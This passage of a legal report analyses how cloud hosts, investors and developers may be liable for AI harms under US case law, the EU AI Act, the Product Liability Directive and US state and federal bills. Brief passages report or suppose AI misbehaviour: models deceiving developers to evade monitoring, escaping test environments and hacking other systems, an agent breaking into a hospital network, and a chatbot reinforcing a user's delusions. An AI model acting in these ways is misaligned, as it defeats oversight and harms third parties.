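In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman doubted that the evidence would support either finding. Google's employees raised their concerns in or before 2021. Google may have addressed those concerns afterwards, or Character Technologies may have changed the model after its founders left Google. If Google believed the problem had been fixed, it did not have actual knowledge of a defect when Sewell was using the app. Goldman also thought the cloud service might look less customized once Google presented its own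 evidence.

What Google's employees knew also fell short of what Garcia needed to prove. A warning that people may read too much into a chatbot's words applies to almost every language model, and it is not the same as knowing that one company is selling a defective app to children. The settlement left open whether a jury would have found the warning specific enough.

Goldman's other worry was mainly about developers. He read the component-part ruling as suggesting that any company supplying a model for someone else's product could be strictly liable for harm the product does. Developers might then stop letting other companies build on their models. The legal test is narrower, since the model must itself be defective or its maker must have helped to integrate it. But a developer whose model confuses milligrams with micrograms may well have supplied a defective component, even if it didn't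 help the pharmacy build the chatbot. If so, the patients would have a better component-part claim against Anthropic than Garcia had against Google.

### Three kinds of host

Under Conway's reasoning, a host that rents a developer standard servers on the terms any business can get is probably not liable. The host has contributed no technology to the model, so it has supplied no component that could be defective. Florida extends strict liability to companies that lease out defective products, but these servers work as they should. An aiding claim would fail because the service is routine.

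A warning might slightly strengthen the case against a cloud host. If the police told the host that a customer's model was helping people make weapons, the host would have knowledge, but its help would still be routine. In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court left room for exceptions, such as a company that provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells especially dangerous goods. A victim could argue that continuing to run the model after such a warning fits one of these exceptions, but no court in the cases discussed here has accepted that argument against a cloud host.

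A host might instead adapt its chips to the developer's model and assign engineers to keep the training running. AWS, which Anthropic calls its "training partner", may be closer to this description than to the first. The help is extensive, lasts for years and is tailored to one customer, so after *Garcia* a victim could plausibly allege substantial assistance. The claim would then depend on what the host knew. Engineers who speed up training learn about memory and network speeds, but they may never see how the model answers a medical question.

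Because carelessness does not count as knowledge under this rule, a host that never looks at a model's behavior is safer from an aiding claim than one that checks. AWS staff review flagged Fable traffic on Bedrock. If those reviews repeatedly turned up dangerous dosing answers and AWS kept running the chatbot, the patients could cite the reviews as proof of knowledge. AWS could reply that its reviewers look for customers who misuse the model and do not check its medical accuracy.

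The third host helps to design the product. For example, a cloud company's researchers might work with a developer on a companion chatbot and choose the features that make it seem human. Those features could make the host liable for a defective component, or for helping to integrate a sound component badly. Its researchers would probably also know about test results. A victim might not need either theory, because a company that designs a dangerous product can be liable for its own negligence.

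Even here, the host's contribution must be connected to the injury. If its researchers had designed only the chatbot's voice, and the patients fell ill because the text gave the wrong dose, the researchers' work would not have caused the harm. The car-seat case supports this requirement, since the court protected a company that had helped design one part but had no substantial role in putting the whole product together.

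The three examples suggest that a host's liability depends much less on owning the data center than on what the host contributes and learns. Google's alleged position in *Garcia* combined features of the second and third hosts, so the case is a poor guide to ordinary cloud service but a better one to close partnerships.

### Why investors usually owe nothing

A shareholder who puts $1 million into a company can lose that $1 million, but does not have to pay the company's victims if the company runs out of money. This rule, called limited liability, lets people invest in a business without supervising everything it does. Lenders, including holders of convertible notes, do not owe their borrowers' debts either.

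Courts can set limited liability aside by "piercing the corporate veil", which means treating the company and its owner as one. According to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Florida law allows this only if the shareholder controlled the company so completely that it had no independent existence, used the corporate form for fraud or another improper purpose, and injured the plaintiff by doing so. Owning all the shares is not enough. Other states word the test differently, but they also look for more than ownership.

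Garcia tried this argument on Shazeer and De Freitas, over whom the Florida court otherwise had no jurisdiction. She alleged that they controlled the startup, used it to avoid Google's safety rules and then returned to Google, leaving "a shell of a company". Conway let her gather evidence for this claim and allowed the founders to raise their objection again after 90 days, but did not decide that the founders and the company were legally the same.

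The argument would be far weaker against Amazon or Google as shareholders in Anthropic. Each holds a minority stake, mostly without votes, and Anthropic is a real business with its own management. An investor can have billions of dollars at stake and still have far less control than a court requires to pierce the corporate veil.

Limited liability protects shareholders from liability for the company's wrongs, but not for their own. The Supreme Court explained the difference in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). A subsidiary of CPC International (later renamed Bestfoods) had polluted a chemical plant site in Michigan, and the government wanted the parent to pay for the cleanup. The Court held that the parent was liable if the government could pierce the corporate veil, or if the parent had itself run the plant's operations, particularly those involving pollution.

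Ordinary supervision by an owner, such as monitoring the subsidiary's performance, overseeing its budget and setting general policies, did not make CPC responsible for the pollution. Courts were to presume that anyone who was an officer of both companies was acting for the subsidiary. But one CPC employee, who held no position at the subsidiary, had played a large part in its environmental affairs. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to consider whether CPC had itself run the plant through him.

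*Bestfoods* interpreted a pollution law, so it doesn't directly settle who is liable for an AI model. But its distinction between supervising an investment and acting directly rests on general company law and applies well to AI. An investor that asks a developer for a quarterly safety report is supervising its investment. If the investor's own employee orders the developer to skip a safety test, the investor has acted directly, and a victim can sue it for that act without piercing the corporate veil. The victim would still have to show that the act was wrongful and helped cause the injury.

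### The Adams estate's claim against Microsoft

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother Suzanne Adams and himself at their home in Connecticut. He had spent months discussing his delusions with ChatGPT. Adams's estate sued in California that December, alleging that the chatbot had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him and trying to poison him.

The estate sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, Microsoft, and twenty unidentified employees and investors of OpenAI. It was the first wrongful-death suit over an AI chatbot to target Microsoft, according to Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*. The estate alleged that OpenAI cut months of safety testing for GPT-4o to one week to beat Google to market. It also alleged that Microsoft approved the 2024 release "despite knowing safety testing had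 been truncated".

That allegation avoids the problem of limited liability because the estate accuses Microsoft of its own act, approving a dangerous product. Microsoft and OpenAI did have a joint safety board to review releases. If Microsoft had the power to stop the launch and used it carelessly, its position differed from that of a shareholder who read about the launch afterwards. If it only received notice, or gave general advice that OpenAI could ignore, it was supervising an investment.

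An aiding claim would be harder. Someone who knows that a company has cut its tests short knows that the product might be unsafe, but that is closer to recklessness than to knowledge of a defect, and Conway's test would require more. A negligence claim against Microsoft does not require actual knowledge, but the estate would have to show that Microsoft owed a duty to Adams, who never used ChatGPT, and that full testing would have led to a safer release.

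A parallel case shows how specific a defendant's knowledge may have to be. Soelberg's own estate sued OpenAI separately in federal court and did not name Microsoft. In March 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause that suit because of the one in state court, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He reasoned that OpenAI's knowledge of the risk that Soelberg would harm himself might differ from its knowledge of the risk to his mother. The same distinction could help Microsoft, because evidence that it knew GPT-4o might worsen a user's depression would not prove that it foresaw a killing.

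The unidentified investors seem less likely to be held liable. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* describes specific decisions by Altman, who allegedly overrode safety objections, but none by an investor. Limited liability should defeat the claims against the investors unless the estate can name one who took part in the decision to release the model.

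In February 2026, over the estate's objection, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped its suit with eleven others in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). He paused all twelve cases pending assignment of a trial judge and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime. Such a challenge led to the *Garcia* order, and it would be Microsoft's first chance to argue that an investor and host does not belong in the case. Murphy's order did not address that question.

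### Musk's claim against Microsoft

Elon Musk donated about $38 million to OpenAI when it was a nonprofit, and his lawsuit alleges that its leaders betrayed the charity's purpose by turning it into a business. He also accuses Microsoft of aiding and abetting a breach of fiduciary duty, the obligation to act faithfully on someone else's behalf. Although the lawsuit doesn't concern a model's behavior, the claim against Microsoft tests how much an investor must know before supplying money and computers counts as unlawful help.

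The court's account of the evidence in FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman* (2026) shows that Microsoft was both an investor in OpenAI and its cloud host. In 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI's new for-profit arm, build a supercomputer for training its models and become its exclusive cloud supplier. It also received an exclusive license to sell one of the models for a year. It invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, gaining wider rights to OpenAI's technology each time.

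Some of the evidence concerns what Microsoft's executives understood at the start. When Altman told Microsoft in March 2018 about plans for a commercial venture, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, responded, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He could not imagine that they had paid for an open project so that it could become a closed, profitable one. Microsoft could point out that OpenAI promised in each investment agreement that the deal would not break OpenAI's obligations to anyone else. OpenAI's application for tax-exempt status also had not mentioned any agreement with Musk.

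In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Musk's claims against Microsoft for interfering with a contract and for unjust enrichment, but allowed the aiding claim to go to trial. She ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, a later stage than in *Garcia*, so her decision gives more reason to think that such a claim against an investor can succeed. Still, she decided only that there was a dispute for a trial to resolve. Daily Journal's *Judge allows Elon Musk's fraud suit against OpenAI to proceed* reported that the trial was set for late April 2026.

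The patients in the pharmacy example would struggle to make the same argument. Musk says that turning OpenAI into a business was the wrong, and Microsoft's investment paid directly for that change. An investor in Anthropic funds everything the company does, including its safety research, and its money has no particular connection to a dosing mistake. The patients would need something like Scott's message, but about the dosing mistake, and evidence that the investor then helped put the model on the market.

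## What duties does European Union law give each firm?

American courts decide after an injury whether a host or an investor was involved closely enough to be liable. The European Union also assigns duties in advance. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets out what firms must do before and after they put AI on the market, and regulators can fine firms that don't comply. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 9, 2026, lets people claim compensation when defective software injures them. Under both laws, a firm's obligations depend on what it does with a product, and neither law creates a duty for a firm that only invests.

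### The roles in the AI Act

The Act distinguishes a model, such as Claude, from a system, which is an application like the pharmacy's dosing chatbot. Most duties fall on the *provider*, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* defines as whoever develops a model or system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name or trademark. Anthropic is the provider of Claude, and the pharmacy is the provider of its chatbot. The pharmacy is also a *deployer*. SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* shows that the Act's definition of that role excludes people who use AI for personal, nonprofessional purposes.

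An *importer* is a firm in the EU that puts a system on the European market under the name of a firm from outside the EU. A *distributor* is any other firm in the supply chain that makes a system available on that market. An *authorized representative* is a person or firm in the EU that a foreign provider appoints to deal with regulators on its behalf.

The Act's strictest rules are for *high-risk* systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as scoring loan applicants, and safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Providers must show that their high-risk systems meet detailed safety requirements. Importers and distributors must check the provider's paperwork, and deployers must follow the provider's instructions and have people oversee the system.

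The definitions of importer and distributor cover systems but not models. A marketplace that resells a finished hiring tool is a distributor, but one that only sells access to a model, as AWS often does on Bedrock, seems to have no legal role of its own.

### What model providers must do

The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the provider of such a model must:

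- keep technical documentation on training and testing, and give it to regulators on request
- give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses *systemic risk*, meaning its capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

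Providers of systemic-risk models have further duties under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and reduce any systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and secure both the model and its "physical infrastructure". Anthropic owes this security duty even for data centers its hosts own, so it has to obtain their cooperation by contract.

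The European Commission's *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules intentionally or negligently. A developer with €40 billion in turnover could owe up to €1.2 billion.

The duties began on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, test a model, require a provider to reduce a risk, or order the provider to withdraw the model from the market. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and hold its formal powers in reserve.

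### When a downstream firm becomes a provider

A firm that did not build a high-risk system can still take over its provider's duties. The European Commission's *Article 25* gives three ways this can happen:

- The firm puts its own name or trademark on an existing high-risk system, although a contract can leave the duties with the original provider.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
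- It changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk, for example by using a general office assistant to score loan applicants.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. It must still give the new provider technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. It owes none of this help if it clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one. A clause in the supplier's terms can therefore leave the customer with all the provider's duties and no right to help.

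The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a separate test for models. A firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change when the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission expects such changes only in "exceptional circumstances".

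If a firm neither knows nor can estimate how much computing the original model took, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other, according to the law firm Freshfields. If a developer used 10^27 operations, a customer who knew that could use about 3.3 × 10^26 before becoming a provider. A customer who did not know and could not estimate the figure would reach the threshold at about 3.3 × 10^24, a hundredth as much. Developers that keep their training figures secret therefore make their customers' legal position less certain.

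The amount of computing used is also a poor measure of danger. A short round of extra training can remove a model's refusals to help with weapons, with a tiny fraction of the original computing. A firm that did this would fall far below the threshold, even though it might have raised the systemic risk considerably. The guidelines do not bind courts, so a judge could consider the change itself instead of the computing used.

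According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, when a firm builds a product on another company's unmodified model, the developer remains the model's provider and keeps the model duties, while the firm takes on the duties for the system. If the developer has explicitly excluded the EU market, a firm that brings the model there anyway takes on the model duties too.

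### A US model in a German bank

Suppose a German bank buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock and builds two products. One is a chatbot that answers questions about accounts. The other scores loan applicants, which makes it high-risk.

Anthropic is the provider of the model in both cases. It is based outside the EU, so it must appoint an authorized representative there, as Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) notes. The bank is the provider and deployer of both products. It must make sure customers know the chatbot is an AI. For the scoring tool, it must also manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep records, test accuracy and security, monitor the tool after launch and report serious incidents.

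AWS has no duties under the Act merely because it hosts Claude for the chatbot. It may have a duty for the scoring tool, because anyone who supplies a model, service or component for a high-risk system must make a written agreement with the system's provider, and that wording is broad enough to include a host. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply.

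Schnurr (2026) warns in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that a firm buying a model through a cloud company may have a contract with the cloud company but not with the developer. The bank avoids this problem with Claude because Anthropic is the seller on Bedrock. If the bank chose one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which AWS sells itself, it might depend on AWS to get information from Alibaba.

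| | Chatbot | Loan-scoring tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Model duties | Model duties, and a written agreement with the bank |
| **AWS as host and marketplace** | None | A written agreement with the bank |
| **Bank** | Must disclose that the chatbot is an AI | All the duties of a high-risk provider and deployer |
| **Amazon and Google as investors** | None | None |

The Commission supervises Anthropic's Claude, while a German authority supervises the bank's products. If Google built a hiring tool on Gemini, however, the Commission's AI Office would supervise both the model and the tool, because the same company made them.

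Most of the entries for the loan-scoring tool are duties that have not started yet. The Act's high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but that July lawmakers postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They did so because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for safety components in products such as medical devices. Article 25 is in the same part of the Act, so its duty to make written agreements is also postponed.

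The bank may avoid the high-risk rules altogether if it starts using the tool before December 2027. The Act will apply to existing systems of this kind only if their design changes significantly after that date. Replacing Claude with a newer model might count as a significant change, but the Act does not make this clear.

### What injured people can claim

Fines under the AI Act go to public budgets, not to victims. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) governs compensation. Member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). The directive covers products that first reach the market after that date, while older ones generally stay under rules from 1985.

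The directive treats software as a product, even when customers use it through the cloud. A firm can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless. The victim must show that the product was less safe than the public is entitled to expect and that this caused death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), or damage to private property or data.

Suppose the pharmacy chain operates in Germany and launches its dosing chatbot in 2027. The pharmacy is the chatbot's manufacturer, and Anthropic is the manufacturer of a component, Claude. Patients who receive the wrong dose could claim against either firm or several others.

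| Firm | When it is liable to an injured person |
|---|---|
| **Manufacturer** | The product is defective, even if a component it chose is to blame |
| **Component manufacturer** | The component is defective and made the product defective |
| **Importer or authorized representative** | The manufacturer it imports from or represents is outside the EU and is liable |
| **Distributor** | Nobody can identify a liable firm in the EU, and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of a request |
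| **Online platform for consumers** | The same, if an ordinary consumer would take the platform for the seller |

Anthropic's European representative could therefore owe compensation for a fault in Claude, even though it did not help build the model. A cloud company could also owe compensation if its European subsidiary is the first to sell an American or Chinese model in the EU, since that could make it the importer. The argument would be stronger for Qwen than for Claude, because Anthropic is Claude's seller. The rule for platforms is less likely to matter, since it applies to platforms where consumers buy, and Bedrock's customers are mostly businesses.

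When several firms are liable for the same injury, their liability is *joint and several*, so the patient can collect the whole loss from any one of them. If the pharmacy owed €20 million and could pay only €5 million, the patients could collect the remaining €15 million from Anthropic, provided Claude was defective. A firm that pays may seek a contribution from the others under national law, so each firm has some reason to care whether its partners can pay.

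A contract cannot limit what a firm owes an injured person under the directive. Anthropic's liability cap would not reduce the patients' claim, although it might limit what the pharmacy could recover from Anthropic. The firms also cannot rely on a warning that answers may be wrong, because a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

Once patients have made a plausible case, a court can also order the firms to disclose relevant documents, such as test results showing that Claude confused milligrams with micrograms. If a firm refuses, the court must presume that its product was defective. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, patients need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, was likely. The firm may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

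In its defense, Anthropic could argue that Claude's error came from the pharmacy's design or instructions, or that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. The second defense would fail if Anthropic's own testers had seen the error before release. Anthropic might also argue that a wrong dose is only information, which the directive does not treat as a product. The patients seem to have the better argument, because the directive's examples of information are things like e-books, whereas a chatbot produces a new answer each time it runs. Courts have not yet decided the question.

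### Can a cloud host be liable for a component?

Under the directive, a component can be a *related service*, meaning a digital service so closely connected to a product that the product could not perform one of its functions without it. Cloud hosting seems to meet this definition, because the chatbot cannot answer anyone if AWS's servers stop. Megan Garcia describes much the same dependence when she alleges that Character.AI could not exist without Google's chips.

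The directive's explanatory text supports a narrower reading. It excludes services "as such" and covers related services because they affect safety as much as a product's other parts do. Its examples include traffic data for a navigation system and a service that controls the temperature of a smart fridge. Both influence what the product does more than a host that only runs someone else's model. A court could still reasonably decide either way, because the text excludes internet access on the ground that the manufacturer does not control it, and that reason does not apply to a host that the pharmacy chose and authorized.

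Whether hosting is a related service may matter less than it appears to, because the host's service would also have to be defective, and a server that correctly runs a faulty model is working as intended. AWS would be at greater risk if its own software failed, for example if a Bedrock filter meant to block dosing advice let it through. That filter is software, so it could be a defective component even if hosting is not a related service.

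Unlike a plaintiff in an American aiding-and-abetting claim, a European patient suing under the directive does not have to prove what the host knew, so a host gains nothing by avoiding knowledge of how customers use a model.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The directive gives much less protection to the bank's loan applicants than to the pharmacy's patients. If the scoring tool wrongly rejects someone, the loss is usually financial, and the directive does not cover purely financial loss. It also excludes discrimination and breaches of privacy when they are the only harm.

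In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made such claims easier to prove while leaving each country's rules on fault in place. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a firm's failure had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A rejected applicant can still sue under other laws, such as those against discrimination.

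### The gaps between the roles

Critics argue that the AI Act is designed for a simpler supply chain than the one that exists. The bank, as provider of a high-risk tool, must manage risks that arise in a model that other companies trained and host. It may not know all its suppliers. Schnurr gives the example of an AI agent that uses an outside search engine. The search results affect what the agent does, but the search company may not know that its service is part of a high-risk system, and the bank would struggle to get a written agreement from it.

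The main reply is that the duty to share information closes these gaps. The Digital Omnibus strengthened this duty by naming AI models among the supplies it covers and by adding fines for firms that ignore it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, the level that Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* gives for breaches by firms other than model providers. The Commission's AI Office may also publish template contract terms, which would help small firms that cannot negotiate with Amazon or Google.

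Schnurr thinks the duty can work if information passes along the chain. The bank would make agreements only with the firms it deals with directly, and each firm would get the information it needed from its own suppliers. This is more practical than asking the bank to find every supplier, but Article 25 covers only agreements with the bank, so the contract between a host and a developer would determine whether the host could make the developer hand over test results.

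Schnurr also proposes two limits on suppliers' duty to provide information. Suppliers would have this duty only if they had a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and they could generally rule out high-risk uses in their terms. He wants to keep rules for dangerous products from spreading to every web service. But the limits would also let a powerful supplier avoid the duty through standard terms, unless it knew of the high-risk use and had accepted it. Microsoft, which could benefit from the limits as a cloud host, was among the companies that gave support or input to the think tank series in which the paper appeared, though the views are Schnurr's own.

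Trade secrets are another obstacle. A developer may reasonably refuse to give a bank details of a security weakness that attackers could exploit. Schnurr suggests that the developer could give those details to a regulator or an independent checker instead, but Article 25 provides no separate legal basis for either arrangement.

Even complete information would not let the bank retrain Claude. If Anthropic told the bank that the model misreads certain payslips, the bank could add checks or stop using the tool. The duty to make written agreements covers only high-risk systems, so for its ordinary chatbot the bank would have to rely on the general documentation that Anthropic must offer to every firm building on Claude, and on whatever else it could negotiate.

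## What duties do United States statutes and bills give each firm?

American lawmakers have placed duties mainly on developers, while the European Union spreads them over several roles. Congress has passed no law on frontier models, but California, New York and Illinois have, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The California and New York laws give no duties to a firm that only hosts a model or invests in its developer.

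### Whom SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to *frontier developers*, meaning people or companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer.

Most of the duties fall on *large* frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all far above that figure.

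New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. It defined a large developer by how much it spent on computing, and it banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. The version she signed on March 27, 2026 closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments removed the ban and replaced the spending test with a revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

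| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| **In force from** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| **Frontier model** | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| **Large developer** | Revenue above $500 million, with affiliates | Revenue above $500 million, with affiliates |
| **Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident** | 15 days | 72 hours |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
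| **Enforced by** | State attorney general | State attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, when it brings in outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

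Neither law sets a safety standard. If Anthropic promised to run a test before every release, California could fine it under SB 53 for skipping the test once, but without that promise, skipping it would not violate the law. The fines are also small for companies of this size. A developer with $40 billion in revenue could owe $1 million for a violation in California, compared with about $1.2 billion under the EU's AI Act.

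Fines under SB 53 go to the state. The law "does not impose downstream liability" on developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Injured people have to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law.

### What the two laws leave out

SB 53 would not help with the pharmacy's dosing chatbot, because a wrong dosing answer does not count as a catastrophic risk under the law, however many patients receive it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve a model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

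The definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. Suppose thieves copy an unreleased Claude model from a data center that Amazon owns. Anthropic's framework must describe how it guards against such theft, so Anthropic needs Amazon's cooperation. But under SB 53 the theft is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, and even then only Anthropic has to report it. A federal draft from June 2026 would have required reports even if nobody was hurt, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, which the state laws include.

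SB 53 may also be hard to enforce against foreign developers. If Alibaba used enough computing power to train one of the Qwen models that AWS sells, the law would apply to Alibaba, but California might struggle to fine it. Unlike EU law, SB 53 gives no duties to importers or authorized representatives, and AWS does not become a frontier developer by selling a model it did not train.

### Do investors count as affiliates?

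Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns that a developer's affiliates could "potentially" include its major investors. SB 53 defines an affiliate by control, so parent companies, subsidiaries and sister companies count. Amazon and Google hold mostly nonvoting minority stakes in Anthropic, so they probably do not control it.

Even an investor that did qualify would take on no duties, but its revenue would count toward the developer's $500 million threshold. For example, SpaceX owns xAI, so SpaceX's revenue helps make xAI a large developer. The rent that Anthropic pays SpaceX would be enough by itself to meet the threshold.

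Because the test is revenue, money from investors does not count. A startup that raised $10 billion, trained a model with 10^27 operations and sold nothing would not be a large developer in either state unless an affiliate had enough revenue. In California it would still have to report incidents and publish a report when it releases a model, but SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers. This is a serious weakness, since a well-funded laboratory can build a dangerous model before it has any customers.

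New York goes slightly further in identifying investors. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* discusses the requirement that large developers file a disclosure statement with the new state office. The statement covers the company's ownership, so it may name investors, but they have no duties to the state.

### AB 316 and the autonomy defense

California's AB 316, also in force since January 1, 2026, concerns lawsuits over harm caused by AI. A defendant that "developed, modified, or used" the AI cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada made a similar argument about its chatbot and lost.

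AB 316 covers AI of any size and has no revenue threshold, so it applies to many more firms than SB 53 does. If the pharmacy's patients sued in California, neither the pharmacy nor Anthropic could argue in its defense that Claude caused the harm autonomously. AWS is less clearly covered. It might count as having modified or used the AI if it added its own filters or ran its own agent, but a firm that only rents out servers has a good argument that it did not develop, modify or use the AI. The law does not cover an investor that only supplies money.

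AB 316 does not create a new right to sue, and it leaves other defenses in place. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or argue that another firm was more at fault. Anthropic could argue that the pharmacy's instructions produced the wrong dose, and the pharmacy could argue that the fault was in Claude.

Defendants in California can no longer argue that the agent made the decision, but they can still argue that nobody could have predicted what it would do. The line between these arguments may be hard to draw. Defendants are likely to rely on the second more often as agents work for longer without supervision. A plaintiff would answer it with evidence such as test results showing that the model had already done something similar.

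### Three federal proposals

Members of Congress have three main proposals for regulating frontier developers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe a common structure in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI and the government could block dangerous models.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, the oldest of these proposals, in July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, but he has not formally joined her revised version. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy.

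| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is bound** | Frontier developers | Developers of advanced models | Frontier developers |
| **Who tests the models** | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| **What the government could block** | Models it finds dangerous | Any advanced model that lacks approval for release | Models it finds unacceptably dangerous; it could also limit how fast capabilities grow |
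| **Who is liable** | Developers, for civil penalties (July version) | No liability to victims described | Developers, for civil penalties and for unintended actions their models take against third parties |
| **Duties for hosts or investors** | None described | None described | None described |

The last row relies on Hashim and colleagues' account, which is a few paragraphs long and could omit a minor duty, such as record-keeping by hosts. But it is good evidence that no sponsor made hosts or investors a main target.

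The July version of the FRONTIER Act would create a blocking power by letting the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order against a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to a federal court in Washington. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a willful violation would be a crime. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so the developer would have more freedom than under the other two until something went wrong.

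The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. The administration is already pressing developers without a new statute, and a White House body called the SI Force has given them until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

The SAFE AI Act draft goes furthest. It would let evaluators test a model before its developer uses it, even internally, and would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, require a company to keep the growth of its models' capabilities within set limits. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, quotes her complaint that companies' models "break out of test environments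 and hack other companies' systems".

The draft's liability rule seems to suit cases where an agent acts against everyone's instructions. If a Claude agent running on Amazon's servers broke into a hospital's network in this way, the hospital could claim from Anthropic but would have no new claim against Amazon as host or investor. Anthropic might then use the indemnity in its standard terms to try to recover the money from the customer who ran the agent, unless the final text prevents this. It is less clear whether a wrong answer about a dose counts as an "action" against a patient.

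Hashim and colleagues think the draft's main problem is time. The emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months.

### Could Congress override the states?

Earlier federal drafts would have preempted, or displaced, much of the states' AI law. Bullock (2026) wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* that the June draft, the Great American AI Act, was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that its "sweeping preemption of state AI laws" made it harmful on balance. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding new substantive obligations for developers on catastrophic risk. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and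 override state AI laws.

None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". If Congress passed any of the three as written, states could still add duties for hosts or investors.

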